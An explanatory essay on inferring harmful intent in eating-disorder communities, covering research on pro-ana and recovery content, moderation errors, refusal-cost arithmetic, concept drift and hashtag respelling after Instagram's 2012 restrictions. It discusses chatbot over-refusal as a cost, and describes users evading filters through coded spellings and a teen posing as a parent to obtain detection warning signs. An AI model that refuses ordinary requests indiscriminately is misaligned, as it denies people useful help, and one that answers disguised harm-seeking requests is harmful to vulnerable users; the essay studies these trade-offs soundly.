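# How AI systems infer harmful intent when communities change their language

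## Eating-disorder communities, coded language and the question of intent

Online platforms and AI chatbots use automated systems to decide which posts to show and which questions to answer. Many of those decisions depend on intent, or what a person wants to do with an answer. A system cannot observe intent, so it has to infer it from the person's words and perhaps a few facts about the account. This is hard when the same words serve harmless and harmful purposes, and harder when a community changes its vocabulary to get past a filter. Eating-disorder communities present both problems, and researchers have studied these communities for well over a decade.

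Eating disorders are serious illnesses that severely disturb how a person eats. *Eating Disorders*, a 2024 guide from the US National Institute of Mental Health, describes the main kinds. People with anorexia nervosa restrict food because of a distorted self-image or an intense fear of gaining weight. People with bulimia nervosa binge and then try to prevent weight gain in unhealthy ways, and people with binge-eating disorder regularly lose control of how much they eat. None of these is a choice, people of any body weight can have them, and treatment can succeed.

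Eating disorders can also be fatal. *Mortality and hospital admissions in people with eating disorders* (Jeffery, Hayes and colleagues, 2025) compared 12,129 people whose English family doctors had recorded an eating disorder with 46,606 similar people without one on record. The death rate was about twice as high in the first group, and about three and a half times as high among those with anorexia. Men with a recorded eating disorder died at 4.6 times the rate of men without one, while for women the rate was 1.85 times as high. Anyone who looks only for thin young women will therefore miss some of the people at greatest relative risk.

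### Two kinds of community, often the same people

Pro-eating-disorder (pro-ED) content presents eating disorders as a way of life or encourages people to continue them. The anorexia form is called "pro-ana". According to *Radicalized by Thinness* (2023), pro-ana communities started on blogs and forums and spread to social media. Members trade weight-loss advice and "thinspiration", images or text meant to motivate extreme thinness. They also give each other social support and a sense of belonging, which matters to people who often feel stigmatized elsewhere.

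Recovery content is made by or for people trying to get better. *ProAna Worlds* (2021) lists its usual elements as testimonials, tips, positive images and slogans. Pro-ana sites also carry tips and motivational images, so a post's format is a poor guide to whether it is recovery or pro-ana content.

Members of these communities also use coded language, meaning words, spellings, images or sounds that they understand but outsiders or filters may not. For example, after Instagram restricted searches for certain pro-ED hashtags in 2012, users turned to spellings such as "anorexiaa". But much in-group language is simply how the group talks. *Safer for Whom?* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes profiles in one such community on X (formerly Twitter) whose owners announce that they are "relapsing" or "in recovery" in the same shared style. The jargon shows that someone knows the community,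 but not whether that person is relapsing or recovering.

The early study *Pro-Anorexia and Pro-Recovery Photo Sharing* (Yom-Tov, Fernandez-Luque and colleagues, 2012) examined 242,710 photographs from 491 Flickr users and described the two groups as "warring tribes", whose members interacted with their own side far more than expected. If the groups were always this separate, a system could infer intent by identifying which one a person belonged to.

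People who post about eating disorders can have conflicting feelings about their illness. Branley and Covey (2017), in *Pro-ana versus Pro-recovery*, read posts from a single day in June 2014 on Twitter and Tumblr and sorted them into pro-ana, anti-ana (posts that object to pro-ana material) and pro-recovery. The posts were easier to categorize than the people who wrote them. One woman in recovery was proud of having gained weight but still partly wanted to lose it. A pro-ana poster could not understand how her disorder made her feel so strong when it was making her weak.

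*The complexities and contradictions of online eating disorder content* (Khatwa, Rees and colleagues, 2026) brought together 13 qualitative studies of young people, nearly all of them female, and found the same overlap. Some people in recovery still visited pro-ana sites, for example to look for friendship. In one of the studies, several people who ran recovery accounts on Instagram also noticed a pro-ana presence inside the recovery community, and half thought their accounts had been a problem for their own recovery. One young woman who watched videos of people trying to show that they could eat and get better fixated on the food and compared herself with the people in the videos.

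That last case is hard for any classifier because recovery content was being used for something other than recovery. *Impact Ambivalence* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2023) examined this kind of use. The researchers began with 23 people from a South Korean online community for people with eating disorders, and deliberately avoided mentioning food videos, food images or delivery apps. Sixteen participants linked such content to their symptoms unprompted. In a second round, 22 people explained why they sought it out. Sometimes the disorder drove them to it, and sometimes they hoped the content would support their recovery. The same viewing could do both good and harm. They quit when they noticed the harm and came back expecting the benefit.

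*Online Safety and Eating Disorders*, a survey that the British charity Beat ran in August 2022, found that 91% of 255 people with experience of an eating disorder had seen online content that was harmful in the context of their illness. It also found that 77% felt online spaces could be positive, so at least two thirds must have reported both. Taking part in one of these communities is therefore weak evidence of what a person wants on a given day.

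### An illness that can feel like the self

For many patients, conflicting desires are part of the illness. Clinicians call a disorder "ego-syntonic" when the person experiences it as part of who they are. *Externalizing your eating disorder* (2021) describes patients who see anorexia as part of their true self rather than something that needs treatment.

*The Egosyntonic Nature of Anorexia* (Gregertsen, Mandy and Serpell, 2017) reviews research on how people with anorexia view their illness. In one study, 18 patients each wrote two letters to their anorexia, first as a friend and then as an enemy. In the friendly letters, they credited it with giving them security, confidence and an escape from painful feelings. In the hostile letters, they accused it of making false promises and taking over their lives, and some who valued the escape from emotion also complained that the illness had stifled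 their emotions. In another study, researchers interviewed 14 people from pro-anorexia websites, one of whom said in a single sentence that they both wanted and did not want to recover. Such websites may attract people with unusually favourable views of the illness, as Gregertsen and colleagues point out, but patients in clinics gave similar accounts.

*'In an otherwise limitless world, I was sure of my limit.'*, a 2022 synthesis of research on living with anorexia, found a link between the illness and identity in almost every study. In *How and why does the disease progress?* (2021), ten women with long-standing anorexia discussed identity; five identified with the illness and five rejected any such connection. *Rethinking crossover and recovery in eating disorders* (2026) discusses patients who wonder whether their traits are authentic or symptoms. Nearly all of this evidence concerns anorexia,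 and it would be rash to apply it unchanged to binge-eating disorder, where shame and distress about eating are among the usual signs.

Still, this matters for inferring intent because a person with an ego-syntonic illness can, as Wang and colleagues note, seek harmful advice without recognizing the goal as harmful. They may ask for help with eating less and sincerely regard this as self-improvement. If a chatbot asked why, they might truthfully answer that they wanted to be healthier, so there would be no lie to detect.

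### Moderation and its errors

Platforms have several tools for handling this material, and most of them require a judgment about context. The bluntest is removal. Under its *Suicide, self-injury and eating disorders* policy, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removes content that encourages eating disorders or gives instructions for extreme weight loss. The ban on promoting eating disorders covers people who do so unintentionally, so Meta doesn't have to prove a motive. Meta also prohibits images that focus on visible bones when they appear with terms associated with eating disorders, but in a recovery context it keeps such images up behind a warning screen and shows them only to adults. A person or a system therefore has to decide whether an image appears in a recovery context.

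A search ban affects the person searching. In 2025, TikTok blocked results for a hashtag that had become linked to unhealthy weight-loss content and redirected searchers to a US charity for eating disorders (Michigan Public, 2025). Reduced visibility is milder because the post stays up but fewer people come across it. Under Meta's *New Protections to Give Teens More Age-Appropriate Experiences on Our Apps* (2024), people may discuss their own struggles with eating disorders, but the company does not recommend such posts and hides related search results. Age limits can also apply to recovery material. According to YouTube's *An updated approach to eating disorder-related content*, the site may restrict recovery videos in which creators detail past disordered behaviour, since young viewers may imitate it.

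Branley and Covey noted early on that a generic warning about upsetting search results also appears to people searching for help with recovery. They have to click past it too, and if everyone does this, the warning may soon lose its meaning.

Software does much of this sorting. A safety classifier is a model that labels a post, a prompt or a reply as allowed or harmful. A false positive is a harmless item that it labels harmful, and a false negative is a harmful item that it lets through. Over-blocking occurs when a platform removes or hides legitimate content. In eating-disorder communities, the usual example is the loss of recovery posts.

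Branley and Covey gathered posts by searching for terms such as "anorexia" and "thinspiration", much as a simple keyword filter would, and classified 709 of them. Only 140 were pro-ana, while 358 were anti-ana or pro-recovery. A filter that blocked every match would have wrongly blocked more than two anti-ana or pro-recovery posts for each pro-ana post it caught, as well as the roughly 200 posts that were neither. Its false negatives would have been posts in unfamiliar spellings, which cannot be counted from a keyword sample. The proportions will differ by platform and year, but *Assessment of Accuracy, User Engagement, and Themes of Eating Disorder Content* (2023) also found that recovery content was the most common type on TikTok. Moderation may have contributed to that result.

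Better classifiers use more than single keywords, but they still learn from past examples. When words change meaning or different people start using them, which researchers call drift, a classifier that learned the old pattern becomes less accurate.

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, learns from large amounts of text to produce text of its own. Unlike a filter, it has to compose a reply. One option is refusal, which Wang and colleagues define narrowly as flatly declining without engaging with the request. Over-refusal is refusing a request that the model should have answered. Safe completion falls between refusal and a full answer, and helps as far as the model safely can.

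### One question from four people

Suppose four people ask a chatbot, "How do people get used to eating less?" The first has anorexia and wants to keep restricting. The second is recovering from anorexia and wants to understand an appetite that no longer feels normal. The third is a parent whose child has started leaving meals unfinished, and the fourth is a researcher. Suppose the chatbot gives each a list of practical tips.

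| Asker | Intent | Vulnerability | Likely effect of the tips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person maintaining an illness | To go on restricting, perhaps in the belief that this is healthy | High | Harm |
| Person in recovery | To understand a changed appetite | High | Possible harm, if the tips revive old habits |
| Parent | To understand what a child is going through | Low for the parent, perhaps high for the child | Little help, and some risk if the child reads them |
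| Researcher | To describe a behaviour | Usually low, though researchers can have eating disorders too | Little harm and little use |

The columns separate intent, vulnerability and effect, which people tend to confuse. Intent is what the asker wants to do with the answer. Vulnerability is how likely an answer is to harm the asker, whatever they intend. Effect depends on both the asker and the reply, so it is the only one of the three that a chatbot can change.

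The person in recovery means no harm to anyone, like the parent and the researcher, but she is vulnerable, like the person who is maintaining an illness. A system that inferred intent perfectly could therefore still send her the wrong answer. A reply that explained what undereating does to the body, left out the tips and mentioned where to find support would serve all four tolerably well, without the system having to know which of them was asking, though not every question has an answer that suits everyone who might ask it.

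When the reply does depend on who is asking, the system needs evidence about that person. Wang and colleagues distinguish explicit disclosures of vulnerability, such as naming a diagnosis, from implicit cues in the person's wording or goals, such as guilt after eating or a community's jargon. Both can be absent, and a stated role can be false. For *From Symptoms to Systems*, Winecoff and Klyman (2025) interviewed 15 clinicians, researchers and advocates. One imagined a teenager asking, as a worried parent would, which behaviours to look out for, in order to avoid being caught. Clinicians who face an ambiguous question can draw on tone, personal history and body language, most of which a chatbot never receives.

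One way to avoid asking about motives is to grade chatbot replies by their likely effect on a vulnerable user, as Wang and colleagues do. They disregard a reply's tone and stated intent, so harmful advice still counts as harmful when it comes with a disclaimer. This seems like the right standard for judging replies, but a chatbot still needs to know something about the user. One clinician told Winecoff and Klyman that a doughnut may be a poor breakfast for someone with diabetes and the healthiest choice for someone with anorexia. A chatbot that assumed every user had an eating disorder would give some users bad advice.

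Refusal also has different effects when the harm is self-directed. Refusing to help someone break into a stranger's bank account protects the stranger and thwarts a would-be thief. With eating disorders, the asker is usually the person at risk, so any harm from a refusal usually falls on the person it is meant to protect. There is still a good case for withholding practical help with a dangerous behaviour, because the asker's wish for it does not make the injury any smaller, and some people do set out to use chatbots to sustain an illness. But Wang and colleagues argue that indiscriminate refusal treats ordinary concerns as signs of illness and denies people useful guidance. It may also reinforce many askers' belief that other people don't understand them. In 11 of the 13 studies that Khatwa and colleagues reviewed, online communities appealed to young people who felt isolated or misunderstood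 offline. A flat refusal could send such a person back to the one group that will answer. This is an inference from why people join these groups, since the studies did not test chatbot refusals.

There is some malice in these communities. Khatwa and colleagues mention forum members who called out so-called "Ana coaches", presumably to warn others. Some pro-ED bloggers also worried that their own writing might trigger an eating disorder in other girls. A platform deciding whether to remove a post therefore has to weigh the safety of the post's readers against the needs of its author, who may be just as ill. A chatbot answering a private question mostly has one person to consider, who may be harmed by either an answer or a refusal.

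## What a request's wording can and cannot reveal

If all four people who asked how to get used to eating less type the same sentence, a chatbot that reads only that sentence has to treat them alike. The worked examples use fairly simple probability to show the consequences, and their numbers are invented unless they come from a named study. "Harm-seeking" here means wanting help to keep an eating disorder going, whether or not the person would call that harm.

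### The smallest possible error

Suppose a share *p* of the people who send an identical text are harm-seeking. A system that answers everyone is wrong about a share *p* of them, and one that refuses everyone is wrong about the other 1 − *p*. A system could also refuse at random, with probability *r*. Its error rate would then be:

(1 − *r*)*p* + *r*(1 − *p*) = *p* + *r*(1 − 2*p*)

The error rate is a straight line in *r*, so it is lowest at one end, where the system either answers everyone or refuses everyone. No rule based only on the text can err less often than min(*p*, 1 − *p*), the smaller of the two shares. If 30% of senders are harm-seeking, the best such rule answers everyone and is wrong 30% of the time.

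The average of this minimum over all the texts people send is called the Bayes error. It is zero only if the two classes never overlap. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, describe it as the lowest error any classifier can achieve. They expect it to be higher for medical images than for everyday photographs, since even medical technologists can disagree about the right label.

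In a hypothetical set of 1,000 messages, 800 use one wording, 160 use a second and 40 use a third. The share of harm-seeking messages is 1% in the first group, 10% in the second and 65% in the third. The best rule based only on the text answers the first two groups and refuses the third. It makes 38 errors, because it answers 24 harm-seeking messages and refuses 14 that are not. Answering everyone would produce 50 errors. According to *Analytical Bounds between Entropy and Error Probability in Binary Classifications* (2012), the Bayes error, which is the lowest error rate possible with the available information, can never exceed the share of the smaller class. That share is 5% here, and using the text lowers the error rate to 3.8%.

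A more capable model can get closer to the limit, perhaps by detecting phrasing that a keyword filter misses, but it cannot go below the limit without more context. For example, *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users react to refusals, pairs a question about lighting a fire without matches with two scenarios: a camper learning survival skills and someone planning to destroy evidence. The question is the same in both, so a model cannot distinguish them from its wording alone.

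Long messages are rarely identical, so in practice *p* has to be estimated rather than counted. They also carry more information, so the limit may be much lower for a whole conversation than for its first sentence.

Measuring the limit for intent would be hard. Ishida and colleagues estimate the Bayes error by asking many people to label each item and averaging the size of the minority vote. With intent, a split vote would measure how much readers disagree, which may have little to do with how many senders wanted harm, and readers who all agree can still be wrong. In the study by Yom-Tov and colleagues, five researchers rated Flickr users as pro-anorexia or pro-recovery, and their agreement was only 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

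### Base rates and context

Most people who write about food or weight are not harm-seeking, so even a good classifier's flags are unreliable. Suppose a classifier reads 10,000 messages, of which 5% are harm-seeking, and flags 90% of those and 10% of the rest. It flags 450 of the 500 harm-seeking messages and 950 of the other 9,500. Only 450 of its 1,400 flags, or 32%, are correct.

Suppose the community adopts a new vocabulary and detection falls to 60%. The system now produces 300 true flags and the same 950 false ones, so 24% of flags are correct. A moderator who reviewed only flagged messages would see a modest decline in that percentage, but the number of missed harmful messages would have risen from 50 to 200.

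We can add context to this calculation using odds. A base rate of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. If a piece of evidence is six times as likely to come from a harm-seeker as from anyone else, the odds become 6 to 19, and the probability is 6/25, or 24%. A flag from the weakened classifier is evidence of this strength, because the classifier flags 60% of harm-seekers and 10% of everyone else. A flag from the original classifier was nine times as likely for a harm-seeker, which gives a probability of 9/28, or 32%.

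A classifier trained on equal numbers of harm-seeking and other messages gives a much higher probability for the same evidence. It starts from even odds, so a ratio of six gives 6/7, or 86%. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) shows how to adjust such a figure for the true base rate. Here the adjustment lowers 86% to 24%, so a developer who skipped it would greatly overestimate the chance of harmful intent.

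Yom-Tov and colleagues found that the tag "thinspiration" and its variations appeared in the photo tags of 36.8% of pro-anorexia users and 6.6% of pro-recovery users, a ratio of about 5.6. But the most explicit label, "pro-anorexia" and its variations, was slightly more common among pro-recovery users, at 2.4% against 1.7%. These ratios can't be assumed to hold in other settings, because the researchers found some of their users by searching for these terms, and pro-recovery users are a small part of the general public.

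In the same study, the researchers also tried to predict each user's camp from the camps of the people they were connected to. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, predictions scored 0.52 when connections were based on very similar tags, and 0.74 when they were based on either contacts or comments. This was a crude use of tags, and a modern language model would probably get more from them. Still, users' social connections were more informative than their tags, and a chatbot usually can't see those connections.

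Several clues together can be misleading if they overlap. Suppose two clues are each six times as common among people with harmful intent as among others. If the clues are independent, the ratios multiply to 36, which raises a 5% probability of harmful intent to 65%. But if everyone who uses a community's jargon also writes in its profile style, the second clue adds nothing, and the probability is 24%, the same as with the jargon alone.

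What people say about themselves is also evidence, though of uncertain strength. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, says that unverified reasons can make a harmless or malicious reading more likely. Suppose 20% of ordinary askers mention being a parent and 10% of harm-seekers do. The mention halves the odds of harmful intent, so a 5% chance becomes about 2.6%. If harm-seekers came to mention it just as often, it would carry no information, and real parents would no longer benefit from saying it.

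### Refusing, answering and something in between

With the numbers above, the original classifier makes 1,000 mistakes, of which 950 are false flags and 50 are misses. A system that never flagged anything would make only 500, all of them misses. Few people would call the classifier useless, though, because the two kinds of mistake are not equally bad.

Elkan's rule is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost, even if this means acting as though the less likely possibility were true. A bank may be right to block a large card payment that is probably legitimate. For a chatbot, let wrongly answering a harm-seeker cost 4 and wrongly refusing anyone else cost 1. The expected costs are:

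- Answer: 4*p*
- Refuse: 1 − *p*

Refusing is better when 1 − *p* < 4*p*, which means *p* > 0.2. More generally, if wrongly answering is *k* times as bad as wrongly refusing, refusing is better when *p* > 1/(1 + *k*).

A chatbot can also give a bounded answer, the kind of safe completion that some developers now train models to produce. Let a bounded answer cost 1 with a harm-seeker, who may still get something out of it, and 0.25 with anyone else, who gets a little less than they wanted. Its expected cost is:

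*p* + 0.25(1 − *p*) = 0.25 + 0.75*p*

The bounded answer has a lower expected loss than a full answer when 0.25 + 0.75*p* < 4*p*, or *p* > 1/13 (about 0.08). It has a lower expected loss than refusal when 0.25 + 0.75*p* < 1 − *p*, or *p* < 3/7 (about 0.43). At *p* = 0.2, the expected loss is 0.4 for the bounded answer and 0.8 for either a full answer or refusal.

In the earlier example, the flagged messages fall inside this range both before the vocabulary changes (32%) and after (24%). The unflagged messages are far below it, at about 0.6% before and 2.3% after. The table gives the total cost of several policies for the 10,000 messages.

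| Policy | Cost at 90% detection | Cost at 60% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Bounded answer for everyone | 2,875 | 2,875 |
| Full answer for everyone | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Refuse flagged messages, answer the rest | 1,150 | 1,750 |
| Bounded answer for flagged messages, full answer for the rest | 887.5 | 1,337.5 |

The bounded answer does well here partly because a false flag now does so little harm. This doesn't justify partial answers in general. If the bounded answer carried half the danger of a full answer and withheld half its value, the loss might be 2 with a harm-seeker and 0.5 with anyone else. Its expected loss at *p* = 0.2 would then be 0.8, the same as the alternatives. At every other value of *p*, one of the alternatives would have a lower expected loss.

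All of this also requires accurate probabilities. Elkan notes that one common type of classifier tends to rank cases correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. A system with that fault could rank messages well and still put many on the wrong side of a threshold. Elkan suggests finding a working threshold by experiment in such cases.

### Whose costs?

The penalties of 4 for a wrong answer and 1 for a wrong refusal are arbitrary, and people who agree on every probability can disagree about them. If a wrong answer is 19 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the two-way threshold falls from 20% to 5%. Anthropic says that some tasks might be dangerous enough to decline even if only one user in 1,000, or one in a million, could use them to harm others. A threshold of one in 1,000 implies that a wrong answer is 999 times as bad as a wrong refusal. Those examples concern harm to other people,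 and Anthropic lists a user's consent to risks that fall only on themselves as a separate consideration. It also says that an unhelpful reply is never automatically safe, so the penalty for refusal should not be zero.

The size of that loss depends on what refusal does to someone who is ill. Elkan warns that costs make sense only when measured from one fixed baseline, and gives the example of a loan dataset that assigned different costs to refusing good and bad customers, although the bank's cash position is the same after either refusal. For a chatbot, the natural baseline is the asker's condition before writing. Relative to that baseline, a refusal leaves everyone at zero, while a full answer leaves a harm-seeker 4 worse off and anyone else 1 better off. The thresholds are the same as before, but it is now clear that the calculation assumes a refusal leaves a harm-seeker no worse off than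 before asking.

That may be false, because refusal could push some of these people back towards a pro-ED community and so harm them as well. If that harm is 0.5, the bounded answer is better than refusal up to *p* = 0.6. If it is 1, the bounded answer is at least as good for every kind of asker, and there is no reason to refuse at any probability below certainty. Someone who thinks refusal protects ill people and someone who thinks it isolates them could therefore see the same classifier score and make opposite decisions. Evidence about what people do after a refusal might settle that disagreement, which more accurate classification would not.

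### Why a coded term stops meaning what it did

So far we have treated *p* as fixed for a given wording, but it changes over time, and it can do so even when no one is trying to fool a classifier.

Imagine that a coded term appears in 100 messages a month, 90 of them from harm-seekers. Then newcomers pick it up without knowing its history, journalists write about it, clinicians ask what it means, and people in recovery keep using it because they learned it while ill. A year later, harm-seekers still send 90 messages a month containing the term, but everyone else now sends 210, so the term's *p* has fallen from 0.9 to 0.3. If mistakes are weighted as before, the best reply has changed from a refusal to a bounded answer. A classifier trained on the first month's messages would still refuse.

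Some of this spread may be deliberate. Yom-Tov and colleagues suggest that pro-recovery users chose words similar to those of pro-anorexia users so that their photographs would appear in the same searches. If so, their attempt to reach people who were ill also made the words less useful for identifying those people. But when casual users drop a restricted term and only committed members learn its replacement, the new variant may be stronger evidence than its root tag was, at least until it spreads.

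*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper about software that tracks students' learning, gives compact definitions of three kinds of change. Let X be the wording and Y the intent:

- In covariate shift, the mix of wordings, P(X), changes but each wording still implies the same intent. A new spelling might replace an old one among the same people.
- In label shift, the share of harm-seekers, P(Y), changes but each group writes as it did before.
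- In concept drift, the intent behind a given wording, P(Y|X), changes while the mix of wordings does not.

*Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review, uses "concept drift" more broadly, for any change in the joint probability of X and Y. This definition seems closer to what happens in online communities, where several things change at once. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) points out that these changes are connected, so the share of harm-seekers cannot change unless the mix of wordings or the intent behind them changes too.

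Label shift is the easiest to correct. If the base rate doubles from 5% to 10%, the starting odds go from 1 to 19 to 1 to 9, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of six now implies a 40% probability of harmful intent instead of 24%. Elkan's formula makes this adjustment without retraining, but only if each group still writes as it used to, which is no longer true once a coded term has spread to new users.

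Pure concept drift is also hard to notice. *Model adaptation and unsupervised learning with non-stationary batch data* (2020) explains that a system can detect drift from its inputs alone only if the distribution of those inputs changes. Otherwise it needs fresh labels. In the example above, monthly use of the term tripled, which might prompt someone to look. But if harm-seekers had left at the same rate as others arrived, the term would still have appeared in 100 messages a month, and word counts would not have revealed the change. Fresh labels for intent are scarce because only the askers could supply them, and some do not regard their goal as harmful.

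### People respond to the rule

Some communities change their language in response to moderation, as when Instagram users adopted variants of restricted hashtags. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between two players, "Jury" and "Contestant". Jury publishes a classifier. Contestant sees it and may alter the input before being classified, but doing so takes effort or expense. Jury wants to classify people by what they were originally, while Contestant wants to be accepted without too much of either.

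Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2. Contestant therefore finds the easiest change that would win acceptance, and makes it only if the effort, measured on the same scale, is less than 2. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that finds that pupils from homes with many books do well. If the school selected pupils by the number of books at home, parents could fill an attic with unread books.

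A classifier is more robust when it relies on features that people would lose a lot by faking. Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, using rough estimates of what a spammer would lose by changing each feature. Removing a link to malware, for example, defeats the message's purpose. Their method beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming.

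Members of a pro-ED community can easily change a word's spelling as long as other members can still find the post, which somewhat limits how far the language can change. Someone asking a chatbot a private question only needs the model to understand it. Rewording is therefore probably easier with a chatbot than on a social network, and wording is probably a weaker basis for judging intent.

Anticipating this behaviour can make things harder for people with nothing to hide. Suppose applicants qualify with a score of 50, and each extra point takes 0.2 units of effort to fake. Anyone less than 10 points short will find the effort worthwhile, so Jury raises the pass mark to 60. Now only people who really scored above 50 will get in, but those between 50 and 60 have to fake extra points they should not have needed. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) describes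 the same burden on fully qualified people. Similarly, someone in recovery might have to explain their medical history to get an answer that a stranger would receive without comment.

Hardt and colleagues consider keeping the rule secret an unreliable response, since information leaks and outsiders can learn the rule by watching what gets through. Secrecy can also make qualified people fail. If applicants in the last example believe the mark is 59, everyone with a true score between 50 and 60 will stop short and fail, although all of them are qualified and their estimate was only one point too low. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) proves that small differences between the real rule and people's idea of it can cause very large errors when the designer assumes that people know the rule.

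*Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2025) applies the theory to social media. In its model, users distort their posts towards a harmful trend to gain attention, and a filter makes some of them stop at the edge of what it allows. The filter can discourage the trend only by putting some posts at risk of removal. In the paper's simplest example, loosening the filter prevents more of this distortion at first, then less. Finding the best filter is computationally intractable in general, though the paper offers an approximation.

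Ahmadi and colleagues' model fits pro-ED communities only in part. They treat a user's original post as what the user really meant and the trend as a distortion of it. But someone who sees anorexia as part of who they are may mean every word of the coded post. The researchers also assume that the platform already knows which trend is harmful, and they acknowledge that user posts have no ground-truth labels for measuring accuracy.

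### Intent and vulnerability need separate estimates

The calculations above used one probability, that of harmful intent, and ignored vulnerability.

Suppose 1,000 people send the same question. Fifty are harm-seeking, 190 are not but are vulnerable, perhaps because they are in recovery, and 760 are neither. Based on intent alone, *p* is 5%. Giving everyone a full answer produces a total loss of 50 × 4 = 200, compared with 287.5 for a bounded answer, so the full answer is better. If a full answer also produces a loss of 2 for each of the 190 vulnerable people, its total rises to 580 and the bounded answer is clearly better, even though nobody's intent has changed.

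Redefining *p* as the probability that the answer does harm, whatever the motive, might be good enough for choosing between answering and refusing, but it is less useful for deciding what to write. A person in recovery who asks about appetite may welcome a frank explanation and encouragement to keep going, while someone who doesn't want to recover may need a different conversation. A single number that combines the two groups doesn't show which is larger.

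In *Safe for Whom?* (not the similarly titled study by Wang and colleagues), Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) show how much a user's vulnerability can affect the safety of a reply to an innocent question. They put ordinary health and finance questions to three leading models of the time and had another model score the replies for safety from 1 to 7. The replies scored about 5 ("safe") when the scoring model had no information about the user, but the same replies scored about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when it was also given a profile of a highly vulnerable user. The researchers did not formally check these scores against human ratings, so the direction of the difference is more trustworthy than its size.

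They then added one, three or five personal details to the questions, using either details that users said they would be likely to mention or those that professionals considered most relevant to safety. Neither kind closed the gap. Waiting for vulnerable people to identify themselves is therefore unlikely to be enough, even if they are willing.

Some company rules already treat vulnerability as a reason for care in its own right. Anthropic lists it separately from the probability of harm. In *Updating Model Spec with teen protections*, OpenAI says it guides its models to take extra care over body image and disordered eating with users who say at sign-up that they are under 18. A model can follow this rule without guessing why a teenager is asking, but the rule depends on the teenager having given their real age.

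## How pro-eating-disorder language changed after moderation

Hardt and colleagues' model predicts that people will respell a hashtag as soon as a platform restricts it, because respelling takes almost no effort. Instagram unintentionally tested this prediction in April 2012, when it stopped returning search results for some hashtags common in pro-eating-disorder communities, such as "thinspiration" and "thighgap", and put a warning in front of others. By late 2014, people were using hundreds of altered versions.

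The main evidence on how the language changed comes from two studies of the same posts. *Thyghgapp* (Chancellor, Pater and colleagues, 2016) described the altered hashtags and how much people used them. *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017) examined who used them. The data give rather weak support to the claim that banning words makes pro-eating-disorder communities stronger, though people often cite this work as proof of it.

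The restrictions were only partial. People could still post the restricted tags, but the tags no longer appeared in search results, according to *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help*, a Georgia Tech press release about the first study. This removed an important way for members with no followers to be found, but had little effect on those with plenty.

### How researchers found 672 altered hashtags

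Because the researchers could not search Instagram for many of the restricted tags, they started in late 2014 with nine unrestricted tags related to eating disorders. They collected posts with those tags over 30 days and listed the 222 most popular pro-ED tags. They then removed any that were ambiguous, such as "fat", or that concerned recovery. They used the remaining 72 tags to gather a much larger collection and dropped every post with a recovery tag, which left 6.5 million posts from January 2011 to November 2014.

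Among the 200 most popular tags in this collection, the researchers found 17 that Instagram had restricted and used these as root tags. To find variants, meaning altered forms of a root, they wrote search patterns that kept some of the root's letters and allowed anything in between, then checked the results by hand. They found 672 variants, about 40 per root, though "thighgap" alone had 107. In all, 2,416,259 posts contained at least one root or variant.

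Some of these choices limit what the data can show. The researchers dropped posts with recovery tags, so the data leave out posts that paired an altered tag with a recovery tag. They also kept "ana", which is a common first name as well as shorthand for anorexia, so some posts with that tag could be pictures of someone called Ana. And by late 2014, Instagram or its users would have deleted some posts. There had been more time to delete a post from 2011 than one from 2014, so part of any growth over time may come from how the researchers collected the data.

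Chancellor and colleagues reported that variants became more complex over the years. Stewart and colleagues measured this with edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one word into another. Changing "anorexia" to "anoreksya", for example, means replacing the *x* with a *k*, adding an *s* and replacing the *i* with a *y*, so the edit distance is 3. The table shows how the variants were distributed by edit distance. It leaves out about 40 variants at greater distances, which were too rare to analyse.

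| Edit distance from root | Number of variants | Posts with at least one | Among the commonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 253 | 41.1% | "anarexia", "bulimic", "eatingdisorders" |
| 2 | 221 | 2.07% | "anarexyia" |
| 3 | 108 | 9.60% | "secretsociety" with digits added |
| 4 | 50 | 10.4% | "secretsociety" with digits and an underscore |

The 221 variants at edit distance 2 appeared in only 2% of posts, so the number of spellings is a poor guide to how often people used them. The variants with the largest edit distances are also less inventive than those distances suggest. Adding three digits to a word gives an edit distance of 3, as does respelling "anorexia" in three places, but the added digits leave the original word legible.

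The community's apparent shift further and further from standard spelling could largely be the spread of one family of tags. Going by the coefficients that Stewart and colleagues report, the odds that a post contained a variant four edits from the standard spelling rose about eightfold a year, with the poster's time in the community held constant. The odds for variants one edit away fell by about 7% a year. The two most common four-edit variants were both versions of "secretsociety", though Stewart and colleagues don't say how much of the group those two account for.

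### Did the restrictions make things worse?

The headline of a Georgia Tech press release said that banning words on Instagram had made things worse. According to the release, users made up new words, which increased participation and support within pro-ED groups by as much as 30%. That figure compares engagement on the new and original tags. Munmun De Choudhury, one of the researchers, said the new tags received 15 to 30% more likes and comments.

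That comparison is between posts with variant tags and posts with root tags, so it doesn't show whether pro-eating-disorder activity rose or fell after April 2012. If the popular members were the first to change their spelling, posts with variants would get more likes than posts with root tags even if the community was shrinking.

A before-and-after comparison would need counts of posts. Georgia Tech reports that use of the restricted terms fell after 2012, so the change in the total depends on how much of that loss the variants made up. Suppose, for illustration, that a root appeared in 100 posts a month before the restriction and 50 afterwards. If its variants added 15 posts, the total would fall to 65, even if each post with a variant got 30% more likes than a post with the root. If the variants added 80 posts, the total would rise to 130 with the same difference in likes.

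Total pro-ED posting may have risen, for example if variants of a few roots became popular enough to outweigh declines elsewhere. But Instagram was growing fast in these years, so posts about almost any topic would have increased. Showing that the restrictions increased pro-ED activity would require an estimate of what would have happened without them. Neither study measured anyone's health, so "worse" can only refer to what people posted and how others reacted.

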